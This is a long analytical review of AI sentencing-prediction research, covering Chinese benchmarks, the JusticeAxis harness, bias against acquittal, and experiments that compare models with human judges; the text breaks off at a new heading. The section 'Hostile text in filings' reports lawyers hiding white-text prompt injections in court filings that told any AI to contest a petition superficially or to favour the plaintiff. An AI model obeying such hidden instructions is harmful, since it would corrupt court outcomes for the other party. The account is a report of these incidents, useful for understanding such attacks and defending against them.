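In every row that has both scores, accuracy is about 40 points lower for the prison term than for the law. Probably no system could close all of that gap. If two judges would put the same case in different bands, a system can't agree with both, and these scores don't measure how often that happens. The highest achievable score may therefore be below 100%, which would put 46% closer to the best possible result than to a perfect one.

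The score a system could get without reading the case is easier to estimate. Kang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their cases, and it predicted the right band 25.2% of the time. Its macro-F1, which scores each band separately and then averages the results, was only 0.04. With ten bands, a program that always gave the same answer and was right 25.2% of the time would also have a macro-F1 of 0.04. The trained model probably did little more than repeat one answer, which suggests that about a quarter of the cases fall in one band. If so, JurisMMA's 41% is about 16 points higher than the score from always choosing the most common band.

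VERDICT's higher score on the 2025 cases may not show that it handles new cases well, because older systems improved too. In the same tests, the accuracy of EPM, a 2022 model that works by picking out the events in a case, rose from 37% on CAIL2018 to 43% on CJO2025, while its macro-F1 fell from 33% to 27%. This could happen if more of the 2025 cases belonged to a few common bands, which would make the newer set easier to guess.

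JPO, the training method from August 2026 that rewards consistency between steps, has a similar weakness on a different scale. Kang, Liu and colleagues scored sentences with

exp(−3 × |*Ŝ* − *S*| / *S*)

where *Ŝ* is the proposed term and *S* the court's. A 20% miss scores 0.55, and a proposal twice as long as the court's sentence scores 0.05. On cases from 2024 to 2026, their best model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.94 for articles, 0.93 for charges and 0.55 for sentences. It could have earned the 0.55 by missing every sentence by 20%, but a mix of near-perfect and very poor answers is more likely. The consistency reward did help with sentences. When the researchers removed it from the training of a model with 3 billion parameters, the sentence score fell from 0.54 to 0.48.

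Chen, Cai and colleagues measured the average error, in months, of L4L, the rule-engine pipeline with a solver. When L4L had to choose the statutes itself, its error was 17.3 months, slightly worse than the 16.0 months of Claude 4 Sonnet working alone. With the correct statutes supplied, L4L's error fell to 12.1 months, compared with 14.9 for the next best system, DeepSeek-V3. This improvement is consistent with how a rule engine works, since the solver applies whichever statutes it is given. An average error of about a year is still large, though a few very long sentences can raise the average considerably.

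The solver also kept most sentences lawful. About 94% of L4L's sentences passed its consistency check and fell within the range set by the articles it had chosen, compared with 64% of DeepSeek-V3's, even though DeepSeek-V3's sentences were fairly close to the courts' on average.

### Learning the usual sentence

In their tests of MSR², Chen and colleagues found that a simple classifier outscored a large language model on CAIL2018, by 42% to 38%. The classifier counts the words in a fact description, gives more weight to unusual ones, and learns which words go with which sentencing band. It has no access to statutes and cannot do the arithmetic of the guidelines. The language model, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters and was simply prompted for a sentence.

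The classifier's great advantage was its training on tens of thousands of past sentences, while the prompted model had to rely on general knowledge of Chinese law. The classifier could learn that a certain kind of theft usually leads to seven or eight months without learning why. However, this kind of learning transfers badly. On CJO22, where the descriptions are almost four times as long, the classifier fell to 33% and Qwen3-235B stayed at 37%.

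Training also accounts for most of MSR²'s accuracy. Its backbone, Qwen3-8B, scored 11% on CAIL2018 when prompted directly. Ordinary training on past cases raised that to 42%, and the full method, which adds searches and a reward for listing sentencing factors, reached 46%. The full method added more on CJO22, where it raised accuracy from 38% to 44%. The searches seem to help most when the cases differ from those in training.

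Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and compared the versions partway through training. At the last checkpoint in that comparison, the full version scored 38.4% on CJO22. It scored 36.2% without the reward for sentencing factors and 35.1% when it could search only statutes. Access to guidelines, precedents and books added about three percentage points, less than one might expect from Deng's case, perhaps because many cases are far from a local threshold.

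### Whether the agents help

Kang and colleagues tested how much JurisMMA's agents contribute by removing the collaboration between them while keeping the system's legal library. Term accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 41% to 30%. GPT-4o with neither agents nor library scored 37%, so adding the library to a single model seems to have lowered its accuracy, and much of the agents' apparent contribution was to offset that loss.

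A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o alone, which scored 37%, and the full JurisMMA pipeline, which scored 41%. The pipeline's improvement on log distance was tiny, from 0.842 to 0.848. TopJudge, a neural network from 2018, also scored 37% on these cases. The pipeline helped far more with finding the right articles of law, which GPT-4o alone did in 38% of cases and JurisMMA did in 87%.

Kang and colleagues took the library's precedents from JurisMM and do not say whether they excluded the test cases. If they didn't, a search could return the very judgment that the pipeline has to predict. Such leakage is unlikely to explain much of the pipeline's accuracy, because widespread leakage would probably have pushed term accuracy well above 41%.

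With the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone, the agents did not improve predictions of prison terms. The full pipeline scored 19% and the version without agents 21%, both below the 25% that always predicting the same band would probably score. Kang and colleagues conclude that the agents and the library are vital regardless of the backbone, but their figures support this only for articles and charges, not for prison terms. A small model may make more mistakes with each extra step, and later agents then build on those mistakes.

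VERDICT reports a better result for the agents. Removing them lowered term accuracy from 46% to 40% on the 2025 cases and from 40% to 36% on CAIL2018. Removing the memory of precedents and distilled rules lowered it by one point on the 2025 cases and four points on CAIL2018.

The same study shows that adding agents does not by itself make predicted terms more accurate. AutoGen, a general-purpose framework in which agents solve a task by talking to each other, got 29% of terms right on the 2025 cases, compared with 35% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Both could search the statutes. AutoGen was slightly better at choosing articles, so the discussion helped somewhat there. PLJP, which has no courtroom roles, reached 44%, less than two points behind VERDICT. On a test of 1,000 cases, chance alone could move a score of this size by about three points either way.

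The example in *AgentsBench* suggests one reason why discussion among agents may do little to make a sentence more accurate. In a case of bribery and fraud, the presiding judge agent proposed 60 months, a second judge 48 and a lay judge 54. After two rounds they agreed on 54, the average of the three. The court had given 58, so the presiding judge's first proposal was closer than the agreed sentence. This is only one case, and the pipeline did beat ordinary prompts overall, but averaging cannot correct a mistake shared by agents that run on the same backbone model.

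L4L's solver reduces its sentencing error more than its defence agent does. When Chen, Cai and colleagues removed the defence agent, the average error rose from 17.3 to 20.0 months. Without the solver, it rose to 25.3 months, slightly worse than GPT-4o working alone.

### JusticeAxis and its harness

*JusticeAxis* (October 2026) tests newer models on audio and still images as well as text. Its dataset contains 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage. For each case, the system receives the evidence, background, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and must produce a charge, a disposition (the type of outcome), a sentence and reasons. The researchers used 128 of the cases for evaluation and counted a sentence as correct only if it matched the court's exactly.

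OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the exact sentence in 85% of cases, Grok 4.6 in 76%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 74% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 68%. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, did so in only 29%, but the researchers raised that to 70% by running it in JusticeAgent, their own harness (the program that organises a model's agents and tools).

A system can miss the exact sentence by choosing the wrong disposition, or by choosing the right disposition and the wrong amount. Multiplying the two success rates gives the overall score:

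| System | Right disposition | Exact sentence, given the right disposition | Exact sentence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.969 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 0.625 | 0.463 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with JusticeAgent | 0.906 | 0.776 | 0.70 |

Without the harness, the open model chose the wrong type of outcome in more than a third of cases and missed the exact sentence in over half of the others. The harness made it much more accurate at both steps. GPT-5.6 almost always chose the right type of outcome, so most of its errors were in the amount.

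JusticeAgent is the pipeline with one agent for each element of the offence. Each of these agents looks for evidence and either records a finding in a shared chart or marks its element as not established. The judge agent can rely only on facts in the chart, and its reasons must cite a finding for every element the statute requires. If they don't, it has to rewrite them.

The judge agent also receives short notes, called contextual skills, on what courts in a jurisdiction have tended to do in comparable circumstances. JusticeAgent draws these notes from its own work on a separate set of cases. A checker assesses each use of a note but is not told whether the final judgment was right, so a bad note isn't credited when the judgment happens to be correct. The harness keeps a note only after gathering enough evidence that it is reliable. Without the contextual skills, the exact-sentence score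 fell from 70% to 65%, and without the chart it fell to 55%.

Replacing the audio with a written description caused the largest drop, cutting the score to 37%. It is odd that recordings should help so much in deciding the length of a prison sentence. They may contain facts that the descriptions miss, or hints about the outcome, even though the researchers withheld the recorded judgment.

Other harnesses on the same open model also did well. One that assigns agents to legal elements scored 69%, two cases behind JusticeAgent, while JurisMMA's design scored 64% and a courtroom simulation scored 59%. Agents are more useful here than on the Chinese benchmarks, perhaps because a system has to combine recordings, images, statutes and precedents, whereas a CAIL2018 case is a few hundred words of well-organised facts.

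### Two ways to get a judgment wrong

Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three reference judgments for every case. One records what the court decided. A rigid judgment applies the matching statute and ignores the circumstances. An ungrounded judgment relies on the story of the case and on legal grounds that the record does not support. For Deng, the rigid judgment might impose the usual term for a "huge" fraud without reducing it for the victim's forgiveness. The ungrounded one might sentence him to less than three years because he seemed sorry, without citing a rule that allows it.

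*JusticeAxis* matches each system's judgment to the closest of the three, based on the disposition and the log distance between sentences. It then subtracts the share of misses closest to the ungrounded judgment from the share closest to the rigid one. A score of +1 means every miss was rigid, and −1 means every miss was ungrounded. Qwen3.8-27B scored −0.34 and GPT-5.6 scored +0.75. The other two open models also scored below zero, and all the commercial models scored above it. The paper concludes from this that weaker models tend to argue from unsupported grounds and stronger ones to recite the statutory default.

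The numbers behind this are small, since GPT-5.6 missed in only eight cases, seven labelled rigid and one ungrounded. The labels are also based on outcomes, not reasons. A model that reached an overly lenient sentence through careful but mistaken reasoning could therefore come closest to the ungrounded judgment without having argued that way. Checking whether a model invents legal grounds would require reading its reasons.

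### Why the scores are so much higher

GPT-5.6 scored 85% on exact matches, while the best Chinese results are around 46% for choosing the right band, which is easier. Better models must explain part of this gap, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are well behind GPT-5.6. But none of these studies ran GPT-5.6 on CJO2025 or MSR² on JusticeAxis, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to the models.

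The supplied materials probably matter a great deal too. Each *JusticeAxis* case includes candidate statutes and comparable precedents that have already been selected. If Deng's case came with the Hunan notice attached, the step at which PLJP failed would mostly be unnecessary. L4L's error also fell by five months when the researchers supplied the right statutes.

In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, a benchmark of 200 American federal cases, the model has to find the rules itself. GPT-5 got the exact offence level in 7.5% of cases with a single search of the statutes and guidelines, 11% with repeated searches, and 15.5% with tools for browsing the manuals. A team of specialised agents got 14.5%, although a content filter stopped it from answering in 35 cases. Its average error was the smallest, at 2.3 levels. An error of three levels can add tens of months to the guideline range.

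The researchers examined 25 of the failed sentencing attempts that used the browsing tools. In 16, the model had started from the wrong guideline or combined the offences inconsistently, though its later steps were often sensible. Some of the disagreements may be arguable, since the benchmark takes its answers from sentencing memoranda, preferably the government's, and human reviewers then check that the record supports them. GPT-5 is also older than GPT-5.6, but the gap between 15.5% and 85% is hard to attribute to the model alone. Finding the right rules among hundreds of pages is a large part of the work that *JusticeAxis* leaves out.

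The most worrying explanation is memorisation. Cases with public recordings often attract news coverage, so a large model's training data may include reports of the sentence. The researchers gave the participants false names, but a distinctive set of facts can identify a case without the real ones. *JusticeAxis* reports no test for memorisation. Memorisation would explain the commercial models' lead over the open ones as well as better reasoning would, because larger models tend to memorise more.

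JusticeAgent's results are some evidence that memory of past cases does not fully explain the models' accuracy. The harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 29% to 70% without changing the model, so the extra correct answers probably came from better use of the evidence and precedents, unless the extra steps also helped it recall the cases. This argument does not apply to GPT-5.6, which reached 85% without a harness. Testing GPT-5.6 on cases decided after its training ended, with and without the selected precedents, would separate the effect of memory from the effect of the precedents.

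## What the benchmarks leave out: raw case files and innocent defendants

Testing a model only on recent judgments rules out memorisation, but the text of a recent judgment can still reveal the outcome. Most benchmarks take the fact description from a text that a court wrote after reaching its decision. By then the court has decided which witnesses to believe and how much money was involved, and in nearly every benchmark case it has convicted the defendant. A pipeline used before judgment would have to read the raw case file of statements, reports, exhibits and submissions, and some of the defendants would be innocent.

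### Facts written after the decision

The file behind a judgment like Deng's might hold the victim's statement, a payment record and the defendant's account, which might conflict. The judge compares them and writes down one version of events. A system that reads only this version starts after the judge has done the fact-finding.

According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), Medvedeva and McBride argued in 2023 that relatively few studies of legal judgment prediction really predict future judgments. Most of them sort past decisions using texts that already reflect the outcome.

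Recent benchmarks still leave out raw case files or innocent defendants, despite earlier criticism. *NyayaRAG* (2025), an Indian benchmark meant to simulate realistic courtroom conditions, takes its facts from 56,387 finished judgments and removes only the legal reasoning. *Ready Jurist One* (2025) simulates a criminal trial with agents, but it instructs the defendant agent to sound remorseful and always to answer "No objection to the evidence."

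The wording of a judgment can also reveal who won. Watson and colleagues measured this at the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides civil disputes between workers and employers. Their models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claim won, lost or ended some other way. The best model had a macro-F1 of 62 out of 100, while law PhD students who read the same texts scored about 51. The researchers picked out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". These were 4% of the phrases the model used, but a model given nothing else still scored 56.

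A result from the same study partly answers the critique. When the model was retrained without the 200 phrases, its score fell only slightly, to 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using finished judgments if they check them for leaks.

The experiment shows that giveaway wording is enough for a good score, but not how well a model would do with no giveaways at all. A language model chose the 200 giveaway phrases, and in a sample of 30 its labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, so many giveaways may remain among the other 4,800 phrases. Some of the 200 may also be harmless. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" could be part of the name of a claim about wages.

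Testing models on documents written before the judgment is cleaner. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse on these documents than on the court's own summaries. This result is still ambiguous, because the earlier documents may lack facts that the court properly learned later.

None of this work covers prison terms, but leaks could matter there too, because a fact description that calls a sum "huge" already reveals the sentencing range to the model.

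### The cases that dataset builders remove

Chen and colleagues filtered life sentences out of CAIL2018. Their filter would have dropped Xu Ting's first sentence, life imprisonment, which caused an outcry, but could have kept the corrected sentence of five years.

Chen and colleagues took this filter from the earlier PLJP study. It ensures that each remaining case has one charge, one article and one term to predict, but it also removes some of the hardest sentencing decisions. For example, a court that convicts someone of several offences has to combine the punishments, and accuracy on single-charge cases doesn't measure how well a system would do that.

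The benchmarks also leave out acquittals. In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked six earlier Chinese datasets, including CAIL2018, and found that none had a label for "not guilty". Models trained on them learn to assign a charge to every case. DISC-Law, a Chinese legal model, did so both when the facts described self-defence and when the defendant was too young to be criminally responsible.

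Other cases never reach a dataset. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, tried to match 126,795 criminal verdicts in Slovakia's official statistics with the published texts. They found no match for about a tenth of the verdicts, and for one court they could match only 12%. A model trained on published judgments may therefore learn some courts' habits much better than others'. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) points out that collections of civil judgments omit the many disputes that settled. Collections of criminal judgments would similarly omit the cases that prosecutors dropped, which are probably weaker than the ones they took to trial.

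### From a finished judgment to a case file

A fact description in Chen and colleagues' version of CAIL2018 averages 316 words, while the Polish candidates had a file of more than 100 pages. A pipeline has to extract the facts from a file like that before it can apply any law.

Bendová and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 copy out the passage of each Slovak judgment in which the court states what the offender did. The extract matched the passage that law students had marked, to within 5% of the characters, in 91.75% of 400 judgments and in 84% of 200 harder ones.

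Extracting a passage from a judgment is much easier than reading a case file, because the court has already written the passage, usually between stock phrases such as "is found guilty that" and "therefore". A conventional program that searched for these phrases did almost as well as the language model, at 89.5%. The researchers could also guard against invented text by replacing each extract with the matching words from the judgment. This safeguard can't be used for a conclusion drawn from three conflicting witness statements, because the case file contains no passage to match.

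The closest test of that harder task uses civil cases. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected 657 Chinese disputes over matters such as leases, inheritance and injuries. They gave models the parties' evidence instead of the facts the court found, and asked them to predict whether the court upheld each claim fully, partly or not at all. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy fell from about 56% with the court's facts to 51% with the evidence. Having the models first write out the facts they expected the court to find recovered more than a third of the loss, on average, across the four general-purpose models.

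Disputed evidence made the task harder. The same four models averaged 52% when only the plaintiff had submitted evidence and 44% when the defendant had submitted some too.

The models also tended to favour whichever side's documents came last. Claude predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 2% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18% when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost outright in 17% of cases. A criminal court could hardly accept a sentence that depended on the order of the documents.

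A drop of five points probably understates the difficulty. Liu, Tong and colleagues took their descriptions of the evidence from finished judgments and discarded cases with vague descriptions from an initial set of 1,000. Real files are longer and messier. But newer models handle long documents much better than GPT-4o did. There seems to be no published test of a sentencing pipeline on complete criminal files, so the net effect is unknown.

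### Hostile text in filings

The parties write much of a case file, and a party who expects software to read a filing can include text meant to influence it. In May 2026, news emerged that a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará had fined two lawyers for doing this. According to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), their target was Galileu, the court's AI system. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that white letters on a white background told any AI to contest the petition "superficially" and leave the documents unchallenged. That instruction would suit an opponent's AI at least as well as a court's, since the opposing side is the one that contests a petition. The court's AI flagged the text, and the fine came to about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to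 manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

A Connecticut judge found something similar in a civil case that summer, after noticing odd white space in two of the plaintiff's filings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that nearly invisible text directed any AI to produce only output that favoured the plaintiff. The court sanctioned the plaintiff, although the trick could not have worked there because the court does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026).

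Both attempts were crude, and a program can look for hidden text by comparing what a page displays with what the file contains. An ordinary lie, such as a forged letter in which the victim forgives the defendant, is harder to catch because it needs no hidden text, and it could take months off a sentence. A rule engine's solver would not catch it either. The benchmarks can't test for such forgeries, since a court that spots one leaves the forgiveness out of its account of the facts.

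### Defendants whom a court acquitted

Zhang and colleagues had to create cases with innocent defendants to test models on them. They took cases that had ended in conviction and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent. In an illegal logging case, for example, the crime requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the model changed the amount to 3. Five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases. On this dataset, LJPIV, even the best existing legal models had an F1 score below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) improved the results considerably.

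Rewritten cases also have a weakness, which is that the changes are often conspicuous. In one case, a man chokes his wife until she stops moving, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building. A model can learn to spot implausible excuses like this without getting better at recognising a weak prosecution.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* uses real acquittals instead. Its dataset contains 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions from South Korean trial courts. The main measure is the false guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom a system would convict. "Guilty bias" here means a tendency to accept the prosecution's story, regardless of who the defendant is.

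The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the rewritten Chinese cases. It then convicted only 9% of the innocent defendants in similar rewritten cases, but 83% of defendants whom Korean courts had acquitted. It convicted only half of the guilty Korean defendants, a lower rate than for the innocent ones. The Korean cases may have confused the model, so the new pipeline without its lawyer agent is a better baseline.

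The pipeline, also called OBJECTION, follows three steps that criminal courts use in South Korea, China and Germany: deciding whether the act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. A young child or a person with a severe mental illness, for example, may not be responsible. At each step, a judge agent gives a first view, a lawyer agent argues for the defence, and the judge agent decides again, accepting only arguments that fit the facts. An acquittal at any step ends the case. Both agents use the same underlying language model.

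In one Korean case from 2019, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, came back to the defendant's home with a knife and stabbed him. Someone took the knife away. The defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice, and the man died. The judge agent first ruled this excessive because the danger had passed. Using only facts in the case description, the lawyer agent pointed out that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the restraint ended when the police arrived. The judge agent then accepted self-defence.

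On the real Korean cases, the lawyer agent cut the rate of false guilty verdicts from 84% to 17%. A neutral critic would probably have been less effective. On a second set of rewritten cases, the rate was 23% with the lawyer and 56% with a critic that wasn't told to defend anyone.

### What the lawyer agent costs

The lawyer agent's arguments also lead the judge agent to acquit more guilty defendants. The share acquitted rose from 4% to 34% on the rewritten Chinese cases and from 10% to 31% on the real Korean cases.

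In practice, the harm from errors depends on how many defendants are innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 are. The table applies the error rates of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Debate-Feedback is a rival pipeline in which several agents with identical instructions debate the case.

| Test cases | Pipeline | Innocent convicted, of 50 | Guilty acquitted, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
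| Real Korean | Three steps, no lawyer | 42 | 95 |
| Real Korean | Debate-Feedback | 21 | 51 |
| Real Korean | OBJECTION | 8 | 297 |
| Rewritten Chinese | Three steps, no lawyer | 27 | 37 |
| Rewritten Chinese | Debate-Feedback | 11 | 261 |
| Rewritten Chinese | OBJECTION | 5 | 322 |

At the rates for the real Korean cases, adding the lawyer agent saves 34 innocent people from conviction and frees 202 more guilty ones, or about six for each innocent person saved. At the rates for the rewritten cases, it frees about 13 for each innocent person saved. The OBJECTION paper opens with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If ten is taken literally as the limit, the real cases fall within it and the rewritten ones narrowly exceed it.

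OBJECTION compares less favorably with Debate-Feedback, which produces fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals on the Korean cases than the version without a lawyer. OBJECTION acquits 13 more innocent people than Debate-Feedback does, but also 246 more guilty ones, or about 19 for each additional innocent person. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful acquittal might still accept that tradeoff.

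Overall accuracy would hide all of this. The version without a lawyer gets 863 of the 1,000 verdicts right and OBJECTION gets 695, while a program that convicted every defendant would get 950.

The pipeline acquitted 404 guilty Korean defendants, partly because the model was weak. It acquitted 370 of them at the first step, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases the judge agent's reasoning found that the act met the definition of the crime, but its answer was "no". A better model should make this mistake less often. But the same mistake could also have acquitted innocent defendants by luck, so fixing it may undo some of the drop to 17%.

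Results with other models were mixed. With Gemma (9 billion parameters), the false guilty rate on the Korean cases fell from 90% to 30%. With Llama (8 billion), it rose from 37% to 46%, because Llama had been acquitting too freely without the lawyer. Among commercial models, the rate fell from 77% to 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly changed with GPT-4.1-mini, from 60% to 58%. All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the strongest current models may need less help or respond differently.

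The wording of the lawyer's instructions also greatly affects the verdicts. With milder instructions, Qwen's false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 59% instead of 17%. In effect, whoever writes the instructions decides how much doubt is enough for an acquittal, a standard normally set by law.

It is also unclear how much a system can learn about innocence from these texts. They describe the alleged facts, and many of the acquittals were for lack of proof. If a description leaves out the weak evidence, even a perfect reader could not tell that the defendant should be acquitted. Still, OBJECTION acquitted 83% of the innocent and only 31% of the guilty, so it was detecting some difference between the two groups. Part of that difference could be in how Korean courts describe the facts when they acquit, which would be another way the texts leak the verdict.

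### Why this affects the length of a sentence

A system that accepts the prosecution's account of whether a crime took place will probably also accept its account of how serious the crime was. Suppose Deng had admitted the fraud but insisted that 5,000 of the 50,000 yuan was payment for timber he had delivered. If the Hunan threshold is 50,000, the remaining 45,000 would not count as "huge", and the maximum sentence would drop to three years. A benchmark would not test this, because its fact description would give whichever figure the court had accepted. A pipeline reading the case file would have to choose between the two figures, and habitually choosing the prosecution's would not lower its benchmark score.

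OBJECTION predicts that sentencing will show the same bias, but it tests only verdicts of guilty and not guilty. The knife case suggests how the bias might carry over. If the judge agent had kept its first view and convicted, it would still have had to decide how much to blame the defendant for holding on too long. It would presumably have set a harsher sentence if it thought the danger had passed than if it took the threats seriously.

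A lawyer agent could also challenge aggravating facts, with a similar risk of arguing away true ones. To measure the effect, researchers would need cases in which the prosecution alleged an aggravating fact and the court rejected it. They could then give a pipeline the prosecution's version, add the defence's answer, and see how many months the answer takes off the sentence.

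## Experiments that compare models with human judges

A benchmark compares a model's prediction with the one sentence a court gave, so a mismatch could mean either that the prediction was bad or that the judge was unusual. Experiments avoid this problem by giving the same case to many judges and to a model. In most of them, the model's decisions varied less than the judges' and followed legal rules more strictly. The disagreement over whether this makes models better at sentencing is only partly about facts.

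### 123 retired judges and three models

Of the experiments, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study in *Justice Quarterly*, is the closest to real sentencing. 123 retired judges set sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the case and asks for a sentence. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason in steps before it answers.

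The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were. The study concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

The first result follows partly from the design of the comparison. The judges were 123 people with different careers, while repeated answers from one model are more like one judge sentencing the same defendant repeatedly. Still, a court that adopted a single model would use it for everyone, so the result is a fair guide to how much disparity would remain. The second result is harder to generalise from two cases, because a model could land near the average for these and be far off for fraud or theft. If the few-shot examples included sentences, they would also have given the models a rough guide to severity.

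A pilot study from the same university, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), found that models' predictions correlated strongly with real court sentences. The models were also about as severe as the courts, which correlation alone could not show, because adding a year to every prediction would leave it unchanged. Answers agreed well between runs and between models, but agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy, because they are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph posted the pilot's data in October 2024, so the models are more than two years old.

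### Whether closer to the average means more accurate

Suppose that judges' sentences for one case follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 60 months and a standard deviation of 10. The judges' average distance from 60 is then

10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8 months

A model that always gives 64 months is four months from the average, so by the Haifa measure it is twice as accurate as a typical judge. But if 60 months is the right sentence, the model gives every defendant four months too many, which adds up to 4,000 months of prison over 1,000 defendants. The judges' errors roughly cancel out in total, but 16% of the defendants they sentence get at least ten months too many.

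The model's error is smaller for most defendants but harder to discover. A lawyer can show that a sentence is unusually long by comparing it with the sentences of similar defendants, but this comparison won't expose the error if the model added the same four months to every sentence.

The Haifa researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the judges' average a conservative benchmark, and argue that a model that beats the judges even by this minimal standard is closer to any plausible correct answer. The argument has some mathematical support. Whatever the correct sentence is, the judges' average can't be further from it than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that gave exactly the judges' average of 60 months would therefore do at least as well as a typical judge, even if the correct sentence were 50 or 70.

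The same guarantee does not cover a model that is only near the average. The table gives the average error in months for different correct sentences.

| Correct sentence | Typical judge | Model that always gives 60 | Model that always gives 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11.7 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 8.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 55 | 9.0 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 30 | 34 |

The 64-month model loses its advantage once the correct sentence is about five months below the judges' average. If the whole profession is far too harsh, as in the last row, even a model that exactly matches the profession's average gains almost nothing. The researchers' defence holds if the judges are about right as a group, or if the model differs from them in the direction of the correct sentence. To assess this, readers need to know how far each model was from the average and whether it was harsher or more lenient.

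A court could also benefit from averaging the sentences of several human judges. On the same assumptions, the average sentence from five randomly chosen judges would typically be 3.6 months away from 60 months, slightly closer than the model's sentence of 64 months, but five judges cost much more.

Averaging judges' decisions seems to help in American bail cases, where researchers can check what happened afterwards, as they can't for the length of a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained only to predict judges' release decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, measured mainly by missed court dates. This was probably because the model smoothed out the judges' reactions to irrelevant details. But in another study the review describes, recommendations from the PSA, an American risk tool, had a higher error rate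 than judges working alone and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail.

Experiments have found model errors that lean in one direction. In another Haifa pilot, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with human decisions in 56% to 68% of 150 parole cases and consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a mock-jury experiment with three models. The models were more consistent than people but voted guilty only 21% of the time, against 49% for the human jurors. Models leaned towards leniency in both studies, whereas most of those tested on Korean acquittals were far too ready to convict. The direction of the error evidently depends on the task and the model, so results from parole or jury cases can't be assumed to hold for sentencing.

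### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) examined what influences a judge's or a model's decisions, which average sentences don't reveal. It used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had first run on 31 US federal judges. The participants decided a simulated appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

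OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and was not affected by sympathy. Law students had behaved the same way, but the federal judges were influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who only applies the legal rules to the facts. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the likely consequences of a ruling.

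Only 31 judges took part, so if each decided one version, there were about eight per version. The bigger difficulty is applying the result to sentencing. In the appeal, the defendant's likeable or unlikeable qualities were legally irrelevant to whether the decision should be upheld. In sentencing, the law often requires the court to consider the person being sentenced. An English judge who ignored a mitigating factor listed in the guidelines would be applying them badly, so a good formalist would not ignore it. GPT-4o might therefore give a defendant's circumstances far more weight in sentencing than it did in the appeal.

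Posner and Saran later repeated an experiment with a more technical question. Participants acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Wyoming and South Dakota make this choice differently, one by a fixed rule and the other by a flexible standard. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. The models that followed the law every time included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the formalism did not disappear as models improved.

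In this experiment, an "error" is any departure from the law. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows, so the perfect score is more impressive for the fixed rule than for the standard.

There is also evidence that sympathy affects models' judgments, at least when it is for victims. People tend to think better of someone's character after learning that the person has been wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found a larger effect in five models than in people. Halo effects, in which one admirable quality influences the whole impression of a person, were slightly smaller in the models. A model whose decisions are not affected by how likeable a war criminal is may still punish an offender more because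 the victim seems especially good.

### Law against justice

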